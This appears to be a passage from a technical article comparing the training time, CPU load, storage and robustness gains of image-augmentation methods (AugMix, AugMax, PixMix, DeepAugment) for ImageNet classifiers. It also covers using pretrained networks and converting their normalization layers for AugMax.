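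On a machine that loads images faster, or with a larger network, AugMix would take closer to three times as long as standard training. AugMax could take up to eight times as long with a limit of five moves, although early stopping should keep it well below that. At the AugMix run's speed, one pass over the training set takes at most 1,207 seconds. AugMax's extra 1,642 seconds equal about 1.4 such passes, while a full search needs five.

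By the same calculation, adversarial training with a ten-step attack needs 11 passes, or at most 13,300 seconds per epoch, but the measured time is almost three times that. The run probably used a longer attack or a slower implementation. AugMax certainly takes less time than adversarial training, but the sevenfold difference in the table may overstate the gap.

### When the CPU is the bottleneck

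CPU work can matter more to training time than the number of network passes. In the documentation for its training library, Composer, MosaicML warns that AugMix can make training take 1.1 to 10 times as long, depending on the hardware and the model. Composer's version leaves out the JSD loss, so it adds no network passes, and the delay comes from the image operations on the CPU. MosaicML used a fast version of the Pillow image library and found that OpenCV, a common alternative, performed no better.

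An example with invented but plausible numbers shows why the range is so wide. Suppose a machine has 16 CPU cores, loading a photograph takes one core 10 milliseconds, and each simple operation takes 3 milliseconds. The cores can then prepare this many photographs per second:

| Training | Milliseconds per photograph | Photographs per second |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10 | 1,600 |
| PixMix, mixing set in memory | 14.5 | 1,103 |
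| PixMix, mixing set on disk | 24.5 | 653 |
| AugMix without JSD loss | 28 | 571 |

None of these methods would slow down a large network that trains on 400 photographs per second. A small network that trains on 1,200 per second would take 2.1 times as long with AugMix. With PixMix, it would take 1.8 times as long if the mixing set is read from disk and 1.1 times as long if the set is in memory. The operation count in the PixMix paper is therefore a fair guide to how much the method slows training only if the mixing pictures load quickly.

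Hendrycks and colleagues claim that PixMix adds little computational overhead but give no timings. A team can measure the overhead in a few minutes by timing about a hundred training steps with and without PixMix, then timing them again with a single batch kept on the GPU and reused. If the reused batch trains much faster, the CPU is the bottleneck, and more CPU cores or smaller image files will help more than a faster GPU.

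MosaicML recommends AugMix mainly for machines with plenty of CPU power relative to the GPU, and for large models, small datasets and long training. Without the JSD loss, it measured an accuracy gain of only about 0.5 points on clean ImageNet, compared with 1.5 in the AugMix paper. Its suggested settings use all 13 operations, including contrast and brightness, so anyone who plans to report ImageNet-C scores should switch to the library's restricted "safe" list.

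### DeepAugment's two extra copies

Making DeepAugment's two copies of ImageNet takes 2.56 million forward passes, one image at a time. Each network receives newly distorted weights about 64,000 times. The DeepAugment paper gives no running time for this stage. On one GPU, it would take 14 hours at 0.02 seconds per image, or 71 hours at 0.1 seconds per image. The images do not depend on each other, so several GPUs can share the work.

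ImageNet's training photographs take up roughly 140 GB, so storing two copies at the same size would add about 280 GB. One published archive, *ImageNet_CAE_preprocessed_part2* (2026), contains part of the CAE copy and is 31.0 GB.

Training with DeepAugment takes longer because each epoch covers three images per photograph. Wang and colleagues did not publish times for their DeepAugment runs, but tripling their other times gives a rough estimate. This assumes that an epoch covers all three copies and leaves out the time to generate them.

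| Change in training | Extra hours | mCE points gained | Hours per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard to AugMix | 24 | 4.4 | 5 |
| AugMix to AugMax | 41 | 0.5 | 79 |
| AugMix to DeepAugment and AugMix (projected) | 181 | 13.8 | 13 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix to DeepAugment and AugMax (projected) | 123 | 0.8 | 150 |

DeepAugment takes the most hours in total, but only about a sixth as many hours per point of mCE reduction as AugMax. Even if generating the images took 71 hours, that figure would rise only to about 18 hours per point. AugMix is the least time-consuming method to try first. PixMix can't be included in this table without a measured training time, but if the CPU can mix images fast enough, its 12.4-point gain on a ResNet-50 adds almost no time per epoch.

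A team with less disk space can save only the EDSR copy, which alone provides most of DeepAugment's gain in mCE with half the storage and two images per photograph instead of three.

Noise2Net, the variant with small random networks, needs no saved copies. It can distort a whole batch at once because it treats the images as separate groups of channels in one large image and gives each group its own random filters. Hendrycks and colleagues found that adding it to the two saved copies lowered the error on renditions from 57.8% to 56.0%. On its own, it gives less robustness to corruptions than the EDSR copy, with an mCE of 71.6 in the PixMix paper against 65.4 for EDSR.

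### Reusing images and trained networks

DeepAugment's images depend on the training photographs and on EDSR and CAE, but not on the classifier. A team can therefore reuse one set for every architecture, setting and random seed, but must generate a new set for each new dataset. If generating the images takes 71 hours and the team trains ten networks, that adds about seven hours per network. Because all ten networks see the same distortions, differences between them will understate how much results would vary with newly generated images.

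PixMix's mixing set can be reused even more widely, because the same fractals and feature visualizations work with any photographs. AugMax's images are no use for training another classifier, because the search finds the mixtures that are hardest for one network at one point in its training.

Saving AugMix's images would reduce the CPU's work, but the method uses new mixtures in every epoch. Storing one mixture per photograph for each of 90 epochs would take about 12.6 TB, or twice that with the JSD loss.

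Anyone who needs an ordinary ImageNet classifier can avoid most of this training computation by using a pretrained network. The DeepAugment repository's introduction, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *ImageNet-R(endition) and DeepAugment (ICCV 2021)*, links to ResNet-50 networks trained with DeepAugment alone and with DeepAugment plus AugMix, and to a ResNeXt-101 trained with both. These networks can also be fine-tuned for other tasks, but a team should check that they remain robust, because fine-tuning on clean photographs could make them less so.

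### Starting from a pretrained network

A team can fine-tune a pretrained network with PixMix, AugMix or DeepAugment. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned with PixMix for up to 90 epochs on ImageNet because regularization methods may need more epochs to converge. For a team without a pretrained network, the total training cost includes both pretraining and fine-tuning.

To use AugMax, the team first has to convert the batch normalization layers to DuBIN. Half of the channels keep batch normalization, and the team can initialize both their clean and augmented versions with the stored means and standard deviations. The other half switch to instance normalization, which doesn't use the stored values and immediately changes the network's activations.

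Suppose a channel has a stored mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and its average on one photograph is 5. Batch normalization outputs an average of (5 − 2)/1 = 3, which preserves the information that the channel responded strongly. Instance normalization subtracts the photograph's own average, so its output averages 0. The later layers learned to use the 3, so the converted network will probably lose much of its accuracy until it has trained for a while.

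Wang and colleagues started their ImageNet training at a learning rate of 0.1, ten times the rate for fine-tuning with PixMix, and they report no experiment with a pretrained network. A better starting point might be a network trained with IBN-Net, an earlier design that combines instance and batch normalization. Otherwise, a team should plan for a full training run, which would take far more computation than the search for mixing weights if the pretrained network was trained on a very large image collection.
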